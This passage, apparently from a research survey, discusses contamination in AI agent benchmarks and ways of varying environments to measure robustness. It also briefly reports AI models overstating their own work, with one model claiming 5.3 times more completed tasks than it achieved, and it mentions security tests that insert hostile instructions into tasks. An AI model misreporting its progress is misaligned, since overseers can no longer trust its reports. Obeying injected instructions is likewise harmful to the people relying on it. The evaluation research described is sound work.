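| Data | An account with 3 contacts, or with 50 |
| Appearance | Light or dark colors, different fonts and spacing |
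| Starting screen | The home screen, or the settings page |

Filling in the templates gives more than 4,300 specific tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Excluding combinations that don't work leaves more than 3.2 million configurations. The software sets one up before the agent's first action. When the agent finishes, the grader compares the app's database with its original state. If the task was to find an account balance, the grader looks up the correct answer in that run's data.

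When the data and starting screen change, a recorded tap often lands on the wrong thing. The blind script still passed simple navigation tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place, but failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering. The three benchmarks have different tasks, so variation alone doesn't explain the script's drop from 71.1% on OSWorld to 6.9% on DigiWorld. But DigiWorld is deterministic when all four kinds of variation are off, and the proof implies that a script should then do at least as well as its source.

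### Checking that each version makes sense

Random combinations can produce impossible tasks. If the task is to send $200 and the account in the chosen data holds $120, even a perfect agent will fail. DigiWorld's software therefore runs three checks before any agent takes the test:

1. It makes sure that any data added for a task refers to people, rooms or accounts that exist in the chosen database.
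2. It tests the conditions that the task depends on, such as a large enough balance, at least one existing account, or room for another saved address.
3. It runs the grader on the starting state and removes any configuration that already passes.

Without the third check, an agent could get credit for doing nothing. If the task is to turn on the bedroom light and the light is already on in some sets of data, every agent passes on those sets.

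These checks confirm that the data allow the task, but they do not test whether the instructions are clear or whether someone can complete the task through the interface. Epoch AI found many instructions in OSWorld ambiguous, and these checks would not catch such ambiguity.

### Estimating uncertainty across versions

When a test has many versions, its score depends partly on which ones the evaluator happens to draw. D'Oro and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty at several levels. They start with a single configuration. If a model succeeds in a share *p̂* of *R* attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is

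*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*R*).

With three successes in three attempts, the square root is zero, and the interval claims that the model's true success rate is exactly 100%. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, this interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time when there were three attempts. The researchers use the Wilson interval instead. With *z* = 1.96, it has

center = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*R*) / (1 + *z*²/*R*)

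half-width = *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*R* + *z*²/4*R*²) / (1 + *z*²/*R*).

For three successes in three attempts, the interval runs from 44% to 100%. In the simulations, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as it should.

They score the whole benchmark by averaging the results within each app, then averaging the 15 apps. They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results. Within each app, they redraw the scenarios, then the configurations of each scenario, then the attempts at each configuration. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the confidence interval.

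Leaving out a level makes the interval too narrow. In a simulation, redrawing only the attempts produced intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the scenarios too raised it to 95%. The researchers do not redraw the apps, so the interval describes performance on these 15 apps, not on phone apps in general.

By this method, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were too close to separate on DigiWorld, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both. Claude's success rate differed by an average of 18.6 points between pairs of configurations where only the task parameters changed. The average difference was 17.1 points when only the data changed, 16.1 when only the appearance changed and 14.4 when only the starting screen changed.

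Much of this may be luck. If two versions of a task are equally hard and a model has a 50% chance of passing each, its success rates over 20 attempts at each will differ by about 13 points on average. In the data that D'Oro and colleagues used to set up their simulations, chance explained most of the variation between configurations of the same scenario. They estimated that without chance, the standard deviation in success rates would be about 5 points. If that is right, most of the changes that make the script fail barely change how hard a task is for the model.

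### What the variation costs

A scenario in DigiWorld has more than 8,000 configurations on average, while one in a static benchmark has only one. Testing a model once on every configuration would take over 3.2 million attempts. The researchers instead sample configurations at random, making 20 attempts at each of the 387 scenarios instead of one, or 7,740 per model. They estimate that this takes a few hours when many copies of the environment run in parallel.

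Building the benchmark also takes work. The researchers had to write 15 working apps along with their data, themes and checks, and they expect that extending the approach to desktop software and websites would take considerable engineering. They argue that the extra attempts are worthwhile. Repeating one fixed configuration 20 times would cost just as much to run but would only give a precise estimate of how well the model does on that configuration.

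## Changing an environment between and during test runs

DigiWorld picks a configuration before the agent starts and keeps it fixed during the run. Other benchmarks put the agent in successive versions of the same software, or alter the environment while it is working. Most of these other benchmarks were designed to test how well agents cope when software changes or fails, and contamination was at most a secondary concern.

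### Kinds of change

Suppose an online shop has sent a customer a grey swimsuit instead of a purple one, and an agent has to arrange an exchange. The shop's software might switch to a different version when the test resets or during a run. If it switches at a reset, the agent only has to learn how the new version works. If it switches during a run, the agent has to notice that something it learned earlier is no longer true.

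Changes also differ in what they alter:

| What changes | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | The exchange button moves | Press the same button |
| Tool names and formats | The exchange tool gets a new name | Make the same request with the renamed tool |
| Data | The purple swimsuit sells out | Tell the customer |
| Rules | Exchanges now require a photo | Ask for a photo first |
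| Reliability | The first request times out | Try again |

A change may or may not alter the right action. If a button moves, the agent should still press it, so the test measures invariance. If a swimsuit the agent is meant to buy sells out, carrying on as before should count as failure, so the test measures adaptation. A recorded list of clicks can break in either case.

A benchmark meant to measure robustness can use either kind of test. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) makes an agent's first tool call fail in one of several ways. The agent should repeat the call after a timeout, but change it after a message that a parameter is no longer valid. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters tool descriptions, user requests, returned results and the conditions under which tools run. Changes to the returned results reduced performance the most across seven models.

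### New versions of the same shop

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, describe ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of an environment. It works in five steps:

1. It represents the environment as a graph. Each node is a piece of data, such as a user ID or an order number. Each edge is a relation between two pieces of data, or a tool that leads from one to the other.
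2. A language model proposes an edit to the graph. It can add a capability, such as paying in installments. It can add a shortcut, such as a tool that lists all the refunds for an order in one call. Or it can remove something, such as access to the shopping cart.
3. The system rewrites the data structures and tools to match the new graph, and writes tests for them.
4. It checks that the graph is still consistent, that the code runs and passes its tests, and that the change does what the language model intended. It discards versions that fail critical checks.
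5. It generates new tasks from the new graph.

The swimsuit exchange is one of these tasks. ProEvolve picks a connected part of the graph that runs from the user to the order, the product and the exchange request. It then creates a customer called Susan Morales, an order containing the grey swimsuit, and a purple swimsuit in the catalog. A reference run through the tools supplies a simulated customer's messages and the facts the agent must find at each stage. The score is the share of stages the agent completes, whichever tools it uses.

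Li and colleagues started with a shop that had 51 tools and generated 50 sequences of three new versions each. In each sequence, the first edit added a capability, the second added shortcuts and the third removed something. Of the 150 new versions, 144 had no faults in their tools. In one of the other six, a missing line of code broke 36 tests, so the system did not build further versions on it.

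The five models completed these shares of the stages, in percent:

| Model | Starting shop | After addition | After shortcuts | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

After the removal, every model except Gemini scored lower than in the starting shop. GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task instead of 8.1, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

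Li and colleagues call these comparisons counterfactual because one controlled edit separates each version from the one before. But every version has its own tasks, so a score may drop only because the new tasks are harder. The last version also contains the earlier additions and shortcuts, so comparing it with the starting shop mixes the effects of three edits.

Chance may also explain some of the differences. In another experiment, agents received records or summaries of work in earlier versions of the shop. The starting shop has no earlier version, so its scores should not have been affected. Yet DeepSeek's score in the starting shop rose from 53% to 68% with records, and Qwen's fell from 59% to 41% with summaries. Unless the setup differed from its description, scores can shift by 15 points or more without any change to the shop.

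About 20% to 25% of the failures sampled from Claude Opus 4.5 came from impossible tasks, which had stages that required something no available tool could do. A language model had rated 200 of the generated tasks, and all of them met the feasibility criteria, so passing this check did not guarantee that a task was possible.

ProEvolve is meant to show how agents behave as software evolves, and its paper makes no claim about contamination. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar purpose but keeps the agent's goal the same from version to version. In one sequence, the agent must always publish a page called `hello.html` on port 8080. Later versions change how the agent deploys the page, where the page goes, who has permission and which branch of the code the agent may use. For this part of the benchmark, the researchers turned 89 existing tasks into 356 versions and kept the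 352 that passed their quality checks. A fixed goal makes versions easier to compare, although one version may still be harder than another.

### Running the same task with and without a change

A paired design gives the agent the same task in an unchanged and a changed environment. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten websites with 149 tasks, then ran every task on the original site and with six separate changes. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with computer science graduate students. Each task has several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form. On average, the models passed these shares of them:

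| Condition | What changes | Checkpoints passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 50% |
| Chaos | Elements move, rotate or change size | 46% |
| Failure | Actions fail with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click, announced | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
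| Double click, unannounced | The same buttons need one, but the page doesn't say so | 26% |

The noise and chaos conditions mainly test invariance, because the agent should still choose the same buttons. The double-click conditions test adaptation, and they reduced scores much more.

People passed every checkpoint in every condition, so all the tasks were possible, but some changes made them longer. If 35% of actions fail, each action takes an average of 1/0.65, or about 1.54, attempts. The seven steps people needed on the clean sites would then become about 10.8, close to the 10.3 they actually took.

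The models used an average of 62 steps on the clean sites and 91 with the unannounced double click, out of a limit of 100. Some runs may have ended before the agent could work out the new rule, so a higher limit might have reduced the drop. However, the models also often failed to detect that they had not finished. In the worst case, a model reported completing 5.3 times as many tasks as it had.

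Like Bai and colleagues' StressWeb, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure robustness, but it changes the information an agent receives rather than changing a website. It has four targets: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool descriptions. In each, it removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or makes something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of change.

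The study used 25 tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from the Toolathlon benchmark, which covers work across ordinary software. Ten models each tried every task once without a change and once with each of the 12 changes. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that each change altered only one target, kept the original goal and left at least one way to succeed.

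Some of these changes also require different grading. In one task about a company acquisition, AgentPerturb removes a figure the agent needs for a calculation. The correct answer is still $5,871.6 million, but the agent now has to ask for the missing figure first. If the change had added an irrelevant figure instead, the agent should have ignored it. AgentPerturb therefore tests both adaptation and invariance.

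The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents (a relative drop of 21.8%) and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon (26.4%). Every model scored lower on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest score without changes, fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

The averages are more reliable than the drops for individual models, because each model's unchanged score comes from only 25 runs. At a success rate of 25%, the standard error can be nearly 9 points, which is more than the average drop on Toolathlon. The 25 Toolathlon tasks also may not represent the full set of 79, because they were the ones for which the researchers could complete all the runs within their computing budget.

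Small changes sometimes did the most harm. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool cut success by 5.3 points, while rewriting a tool's description cut it by 21.1. One description was rewritten to say that a tool could read only certain types of file, although the tool had not changed. Using the tool would not have produced an error, so the agent had no obvious sign that the description was wrong. Each of the two groups contained only 19 changes, but the pattern fits the researchers' review of 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model flagged a possible problem in only three of those runs, and it never flagged a possible change to its instructions or tools.

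### Changes while the agent is working

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 tools meaningless names such as `fn_x9`, so the agent has to discover what each one does by trying it. The agent works through five tasks in one continuous run and can use what it learned in earlier tasks to complete later ones. In the drift condition, seven of the 28 names swap tools before each new task. The agent still needs the same tools but has to call them by different names.

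Across 15 models without a separate memory, the average share of runs in which the agent completed all five tasks was:

| Condition | Runs completed |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary tool names | 93% |
| Meaningless names | 32% |
| Meaningless names, 15% of calls fail | 26% |
| Meaningless names that also drift | 23% |
| Meaningless names, some tasks with a ten-action limit | 19% |
| All of these changes together | 3% |

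Completing all five tasks is a strict standard, since an agent with an independent 80% chance on each task would do so only 33% of the time. With all the changes together, the agents solved an average of 0.84 tasks per run, compared with 4.88 when the tools had ordinary names. The strongest models did well with drift alone. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every run with meaningless names, whether or not they drifted, but completed none with all the changes together.

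Even when the agents succeeded, they recovered from drift inefficiently. The names always move in a cycle, so an agent that already knows all the tools can follow the cycle to find a tool's new name. Suppose tools A, B and C used to read files, list folders and test a connection, in that order. After the change, B reads files, C lists folders and A tests the connection. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and finds that it now tests the connection. C used to do that, so the agent tries C and finds that it now lists folders. B used to list folders, so the agent tries B and finds the file reader.

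With seven names in the cycle, this takes at most six extra calls to find a tool. Each task needs four tools, and the probability that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4) = 0.71,

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from *n*. Multiplying by six gives about 4.2 extra calls per change. Claude Sonnet 5 instead used 194 actions per run with drift and 116 without it, or about 19 extra for each of the four changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Claude had used only about 22 of the 28 tools successfully by the end of the first task, and the method assumes that it knows them all.

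ScrambleToolBench addresses contamination more directly than most of these designs. Toh and colleagues say they want to separate reasoning from memorized knowledge, and they generate tasks from templates so that agents cannot memorize fixed solutions. But they mostly remove general knowledge that a model can have without having seen any of the benchmark, such as what a tool called `read_file` is likely to do.

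*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserts events into existing tasks. For example, another customer might take the last hotel room, or a typhoon warning might make a trip unwise. The agent receives notifications of some events and has to discover others itself.

An event can occur in three ways. It can follow a particular action, such as checking whether a room is free. It can occur at random, with a set probability at each step. Or it can occur at a certain time on a virtual clock:

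new time = old time + duration assigned to the action.

If a search counts as two minutes and opening a calendar as one, an event scheduled for minute three will happen after the agent has done both. The time the model takes to answer doesn't count, so a slow model and a fast one that take the same actions meet the event at the same point.

The grading has to change along with the task. Suppose an agent is booking a room for a meeting at 15:30, and the user moves the meeting to 16:00 while the agent is working. The original grader would reject a booking at the correct new time, so DynaWeave changes the expected time to 16:00 and keeps the other checks. If it removed the time check instead, the grader would accept a booking at any time. If a room becomes unavailable, the agent must find another room, but the grader still checks for the original time because nobody has allowed the agent to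 change it.

DynaWeave revises a check only if the event happens during the run. It accepts a new grader only if that grader gives the same results as the original when there are no events. In stricter tests, the grader must also reject the old solution after an event and accept one adapted to the event.

The system's main purpose is to train agents to adapt. The researchers used it to collect 2,095 successful runs in 36 environments, then trained three small Qwen models on those runs. The smallest model improved from 3.0% to 70.3% on CostBench, a separate travel-planning benchmark in which tool costs change or tools stop working.

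### When a changed task is still the same task

Fidelity compares a clean model's results before and after an alteration. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose a check that needs no model. A person writes a contract for each task, stating what defines it, which edits are allowed and what counts as finishing it. Software then asks four questions about each altered version:

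1. Is the data complete and in the right format?
2. Does the contract allow this edit?
3. Are the essential facts, the relations between them and the required outcome unchanged?
4. Can the agent still reach that outcome by an approved route?

Suppose the task is to pay an invoice to company A, and the agent can use either of two payment services. If the usual service stops working, the task is the same, but the agent needs a new plan that uses the other service. Changing the invoice to name company B is a small edit, but it creates a different task. If both services stop working, the task is impossible.

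An impossible task is easy to miss because the benchmark records a failure, just as it would for a weak agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an example in OSWorld. One task concerns the computer's battery percentage, but OSWorld's virtual machine has no battery data. Moving a working version of this task to a machine without a battery would make it impossible with no warning. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures. In 4.7% of them the task was broken, and in another 10.7% the grader had rejected a correct result.

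Replaying a saved solution, a common way to check a task, can wrongly pass or wrongly fail it. Shahriyar and colleagues made six versions of each of 16 small tasks that had a usual route and a backup. The tasks were simple enough for software to search every possible route.

| Version | Saved solution works | Valid version of the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
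| Usual route disabled | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Usual route renamed | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| An extra recipient also accepted | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

If an old plan fails when replayed, that shows only that this plan has stopped working. The task may have changed even if the replay succeeds, because the definition of success may be different. DynaWeave's strict tests avoid the problem with failed replays by requiring both that an old solution fails and that an adapted one works.

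Measuring text similarity can't replace these checks. Shahriyar and colleagues' main tests, which concern security, added hostile notes with instructions to do something else but left the agent's real task unchanged. With thresholds set on harmless edits, similarity rules rejected 24% to 45% of these valid tests. They also accepted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task, such as replacing the company to pay. Adding a long note can change the text more than replacing one name, even though only the replacement changes the task.

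The contract still depends on its writer's judgment. In another test with 192 altered tasks, a contract that approved only the usual route accepted 64 of them. Approving the backup route as well raised this to 80, and ignoring who received the payment or report raised it to 128. Contracts are also hard to write for open-ended tasks, where it may not be clear which facts are essential.

### Repeating a test that changes

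To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator has to give both the same changes. Restoring a snapshot of the shop returns its files, accounts and data to their original state, and using the same seed then gives both agents the same order and layout. The evaluator also has to record the software and grader versions, because the same seed may produce a different test after an update.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) combines fixed starting states with a schedule of rule changes between tasks. Before testing any agents, the researchers replay their reference solutions in order and apply each change at its scheduled point. The benchmark measures whether agents can learn from experience and keep that knowledge up to date.

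Two agents tested with the same seed may receive the same random numbers but still meet different events, because one may finish before an event occurs. If an event has a 20% chance of occurring at each step, the chance that it occurs at some point is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, in a three-step run and 89% in a ten-step run. Scheduling the event after a particular action can make the comparison fairer, provided that both agents take that action.

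Publishing a seed lets other researchers repeat a test's random choices, but it also makes the test easier to leak. ToolRobustBench, for example, publishes the seed 20260511, which it uses to choose 16 of its 40 tools. If a benchmark always uses the same public seed, every agent gets the same changes, and a developer can accidentally train on them. PARAMETR-Bench keeps some of its seeds private for this reason.

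*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) goes further and explicitly presents part of its design as protection against contamination. It tests whether software agents remember information from earlier sessions. Some answers are random strings that the benchmark generates only after its public files are final, and the agent receives the information needed to answer in an earlier session. An agent that does not remember that session has to guess the string, even if it has memorized all the public code and descriptions. The generator keeps these strings out of its logs, which reduces the risk of a leak but prevents anyone from using the logs to repeat a run exactly. The protection covers only the parts of the benchmark that depend on these strings, and it fails if someone accidentally puts the hidden answers where the agent can read them.

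## Whether runtime changes remove the effect of contamination

The argument for changing an environment at runtime has four premises:

1. Exposure raises a model's score because the model has stored specifics, such as answers or sequences of actions.
2. Changing the environment makes those specifics useless.
3. The changed task measures the same ability as the original.
4. Developers cannot win the advantage back by training on changed versions.

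The replay script of D'Oro and colleagues fits the first two premises well, because it contains only stored actions and most of them fail on a phone that varies. A trained model may have learned much more than a set of actions from the same exposure.

### Why a lower score proves little

Suppose a model scores 65% on the original tasks and 47% on changed versions. It is tempting to read the 18-point drop as score inflation, but the changed tasks may simply be harder. To separate the two, an evaluator also needs a clean model's scores. Here is an invented example:

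| | Original test | Changed test | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Exposed model | 65% | 47% | 18 points |
| Advantage from exposure | 15 points | 3 points | 12 points |

The clean model had no advantage to lose, so its 6-point drop measures the added difficulty. The exposed model loses those 6 points and another 12. The change has therefore removed

(65 − 50) − (47 − 44) = 12 points

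of the original 15-point advantage, or 80%.

The exposed model's two scores would fit other explanations equally well. If the clean model had scored 32% on the changed test, the exposed model's advantage would still be 15 points, and the change would only have made the test harder. If the clean model had scored 47%, the change would have removed the advantage. Robustness studies that run released agents with and without a change cannot tell these cases apart, because they have no clean model for comparison.

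The four scores can mislead if the change is so drastic that both models fail almost every task, since that would remove the advantage as well. The clean model should therefore still pass a fair share of the changed tasks. Small remaining advantages are also hard to measure. With 500 tasks and independent results, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks.

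Outsiders rarely have an uncontaminated version of a released model to fill in such a table. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models do not even have public figures on the overlap between training and test data. So the evidence has to come from researchers who train the models themselves.

### Leaks that teach more than the leaked items

Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments on MuSR supply all four scores for questions, if their 125 unleaked problems count as the changed test. Models that trained on exact or reworded copies of the leaked half had these advantages over models fine-tuned on ordinary data alone, in percentage points:

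| Model | Exact copies: leaked problems | Exact copies: new problems | Reworded copies: leaked problems | Reworded copies: new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.0 | 0.2 | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are from five passes through the data and the others from ten.

Switching to new problems removed 61% to 99% of the advantage from exact copies, but only 16% to 33% of the advantage from reworded ones. The models that saw several rewordings of each problem had probably learned how MuSR problems work in general. The exact percentages are uncertain because each half had only 125 problems, but all three models showed the same pattern. This counts against the first premise, because a model gains more than stored answers when problems leak as paraphrases.

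*JudgeAgent* (2025) reports a more favorable result for a system that generates follow-up questions from a benchmark's original ones. Fine-tuning models on the original questions clearly raised their scores on those questions, but raised their scores on the generated ones much less. A generated question can differ from its source much more than one MuSR problem differs from another, which may explain the more favorable result.

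### An agent trained on one set of tools

For agents, the closest published match to the four-score comparison appears to be an experiment in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026). They built a small environment with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. In one task, the agent gets a phone number and has to find the coordinates of the place it belongs to. No tool does this directly, so the agent first looks up the place's name from the number, then the coordinates from the name.

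The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 such tasks, using supervised fine-tuning for one version and reinforcement learning for another. They tested both versions and the untrained model on 880 tasks about other places, then altered the tools in various ways. These are some of the results:

| Test | Untrained model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Advantage, fine-tuning | Advantage, reinforcement learning |
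| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tools | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% | 53 points | 62 points |
| A tool gets a random name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 43 points | 64 points |
| Medical services replace places | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% | 32 points | 61 points |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 19 points | 23 points |

The second row averages three tests, each of which renamed a different tool.

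Random names and a new subject hardly affected the advantage from reinforcement learning. It shrank only when the researchers reversed the order of the tools, so that a name led to a phone number instead of the other way round. The tool descriptions stated the new order, but both trained models often acted as if the old one still applied. A runtime change that renames tools or replaces the data would therefore have left this agent's advantage almost intact.

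Memorized habits can also lower a model's score when the test changes. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the model scored 80.8% with the original tools and 13.4% with the reversed ones, below the untrained model's 20.2%. Between 400 and 800 steps, its score rose by only 1.5 points with the original tools but nearly tripled with the reversed ones. Lv and colleagues do not explain this jump, and it is a reason not to rely on the result from any single stage of training.

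The experiment does not measure contamination itself, because its training and test tasks do not overlap. The trained models had practiced in the environment but had not seen the test tasks. To measure contamination directly, researchers could train one copy of an agent on the benchmark's own tasks and another on the same number of different tasks in the same environment, then test both before and after a runtime change. Without such an experiment, nobody can say what share of the score inflation on a leaked agent benchmark a runtime change removes.

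### What survives a change

An agent can know an application without having seen the test. *WorkArena++* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks on a business software platform, notes that language models probably learned about the platform from its public documentation and support forums, while most of the people who tried the tasks hardly knew it. A new seed can change which record the agent has to edit, but it doesn't move the menus described in the documentation.

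A solution strategy can still work after the application changes. In the medical version of Lv and colleagues' environment, an agent can go from an emergency hotline to the name of a clinic and then to its location, using the same steps it learned for phone numbers in Beijing but with different words.

Knowledge of the task template is the hardest advantage to remove, because it helps with every instance that the template produces. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents remember what happened to them in a game. The agent plays first, and a program then generates about 80 questions on that playthrough, so the questions and answers do not exist before the test. One question might be, "What was the longest consecutive run of MOVE_UP?" An agent whose training data included the templates could count repeated moves while it played, in case this question came up.

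Li and colleagues list contamination among the limits of their benchmark, describing it as "reduced but not eliminated", because the program that writes the questions is fixed and a model could memorize its templates or train on similar questions. They do not measure the size of the remaining advantage. They report that accuracy varies little between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.5 points, but this does not rule out contamination, since a model that knew the templates could score equally well on every seed. Their published experiments with the visual game use only five seeds, each of which fixes the map, so a later model could also learn those maps.

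### Whether the changed task measures the same ability

Some changes require a skill that the original task did not. AIME does not allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, as Bean and colleagues point out. If a template replaces these with arbitrary numbers, the problem tests arithmetic as well as mathematical insight.

When the new version uses larger numbers, the drop in score partly measures arithmetic, so it is no longer an estimate of contamination. The new version may still be a better test of general mathematical problem-solving, because success with convenient numbers may not predict success with large ones. Bean and colleagues advise researchers who adapt a benchmark to report results on both versions and explain how each change improves the measurement.

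By testing a clean model, an evaluator can detect that a change makes a task harder, but may not detect that the task now tests something else. In another of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool the agent needs fails permanently, and the agent should say that it cannot answer. The untrained model did so in 12.2% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 0.2%, because the fine-tuned model had learned to treat every task as answerable. If an evaluator added such tasks to the changed test, the trained model would lose more points than the untrained one, and the usual subtraction would count the difference as contamination that the change had removed.

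Evaluators can guard against this by treating a version that changes the correct response as a separate test. They can also check whether several models known to be uncontaminated rank in roughly the same order on the original and changed versions. If they do not, the versions probably measure different abilities.

### Training on the changes

A developer who knows how a benchmark varies can train on similar variations. Lv and colleagues did this to make their agent more robust, replacing 30% of the fine-tuning data with runs altered to include renamed tools, unexpected results and failures with no solution. They generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test.

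One test kept the name of the tool for adult ticket prices but changed its description to prohibit that use. The ordinary fine-tuned model lost 50.4% of its accuracy, while the model trained on altered runs lost 4.1%. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the model's rate of correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

Other tools make this kind of training easier. *EnvHarness* (2026) customizes existing benchmark environments so that agents can practice what they do badly. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, skills that agents extracted from the customized environments raised success rates by up to 9.0 points more than skills from the original ones. On SWE-bench Verified, they beat skills from SWE-smith, a system built for coding agents, by 2.46 points. *AgentRobustBench* includes a recipe for reinforcement learning with randomized tools alongside its test, though its 199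 test tasks are separate from the training data.

These results contradict the fourth premise, but some of the regained points reflect real improvement. An agent has improved if it has learned to read tool descriptions before using a tool. But learning the ten color schemes and ten starting screens of each DigiWorld app may not help it in a sixteenth app. DigiWorld's millions of configurations are combinations of far fewer parts, so a developer could train on all the parts without covering most of the combinations.

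As with PARAMETR-Bench, testing with private seeds does not show whether an agent has learned the generator. To detect this, an evaluator would have to withhold whole applications, task templates or kinds of change. A much higher score on the published ones than on the withheld ones would suggest that the agent had learned the generator, provided that uncontaminated models find both equally difficult.

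Developers can check their training tasks for copies of benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks for matching text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find a copied task, but it is not meant to rule out practice on tasks of the same type.

### Giving every model the same practice

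Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can effectively detect or forbid training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so they propose giving every model the same training on such tasks before the test.

Their study covers 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had chat training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention pre-training on instructions and exam-style questions. For each benchmark, they fitted the formula

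*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in pre-training, *c*ₑ is the point where accuracy begins to rise above guessing, *α* is how fast it then rises, *r* is the accuracy of guessing and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of newer models at the same amount of computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

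The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same training material for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, *θ* was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material.

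To check the method, the researchers deliberately created the same kind of advantage. They trained copies of the older models on practice material and left the originals unchanged, which produced a gap similar to the one between old and new models. Training both the copies and the originals further on practice material closed the gap.

The researchers also found evidence that newer models led on MMLU mainly because they had become better at multiple-choice tests, not because they had memorized the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, are usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant advantage on them. When the researchers presented the same questions with all the options listed, as in MMLU, newer models outperformed older ones. When they scored MMLU by answer text, the newer models' lead disappeared.

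Giving models equal practice moved them by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and by as many as 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Paraphrasing benchmark questions had a much smaller effect in Xiao and Cheng's study, where no model moved more than three places. The two studies used different models, but a simple explanation for the difference is that a paraphrased multiple-choice question is still multiple-choice, so a model with more practice keeps its advantage.

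The researchers compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organizers let everyone train that way rather than ban it. A ban on similar preparation would be hard to enforce for language models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that further training can hide even a direct leak from detectors.

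Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that equal practice has drawbacks. A fair comparison usually requires substantial fine-tuning, and good practice material may be expensive or unavailable. If one developer owns a large private collection of similar tasks, others may be unable to match it. Practice also does not erase memorized answers. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found that further training on a benchmark's official practice questions could reopen the gap between exposed and clean models, so the test would still need new items.

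For an agent benchmark, an evaluator could combine the two remedies by letting every agent practice on public seeds and then testing it on private ones. In the invented example, suppose this practice raised the clean model from 44% to 47% on the changed test and left the exposed model at 47%. The exposed model's remaining 3-point advantage would then have come from familiarity with the environment. Practice is easiest to provide for models whose weights are public. With a commercial model, the evaluator would need either access to fine-tuning or a way to fit the practice into the prompt.

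### When practice is real learning

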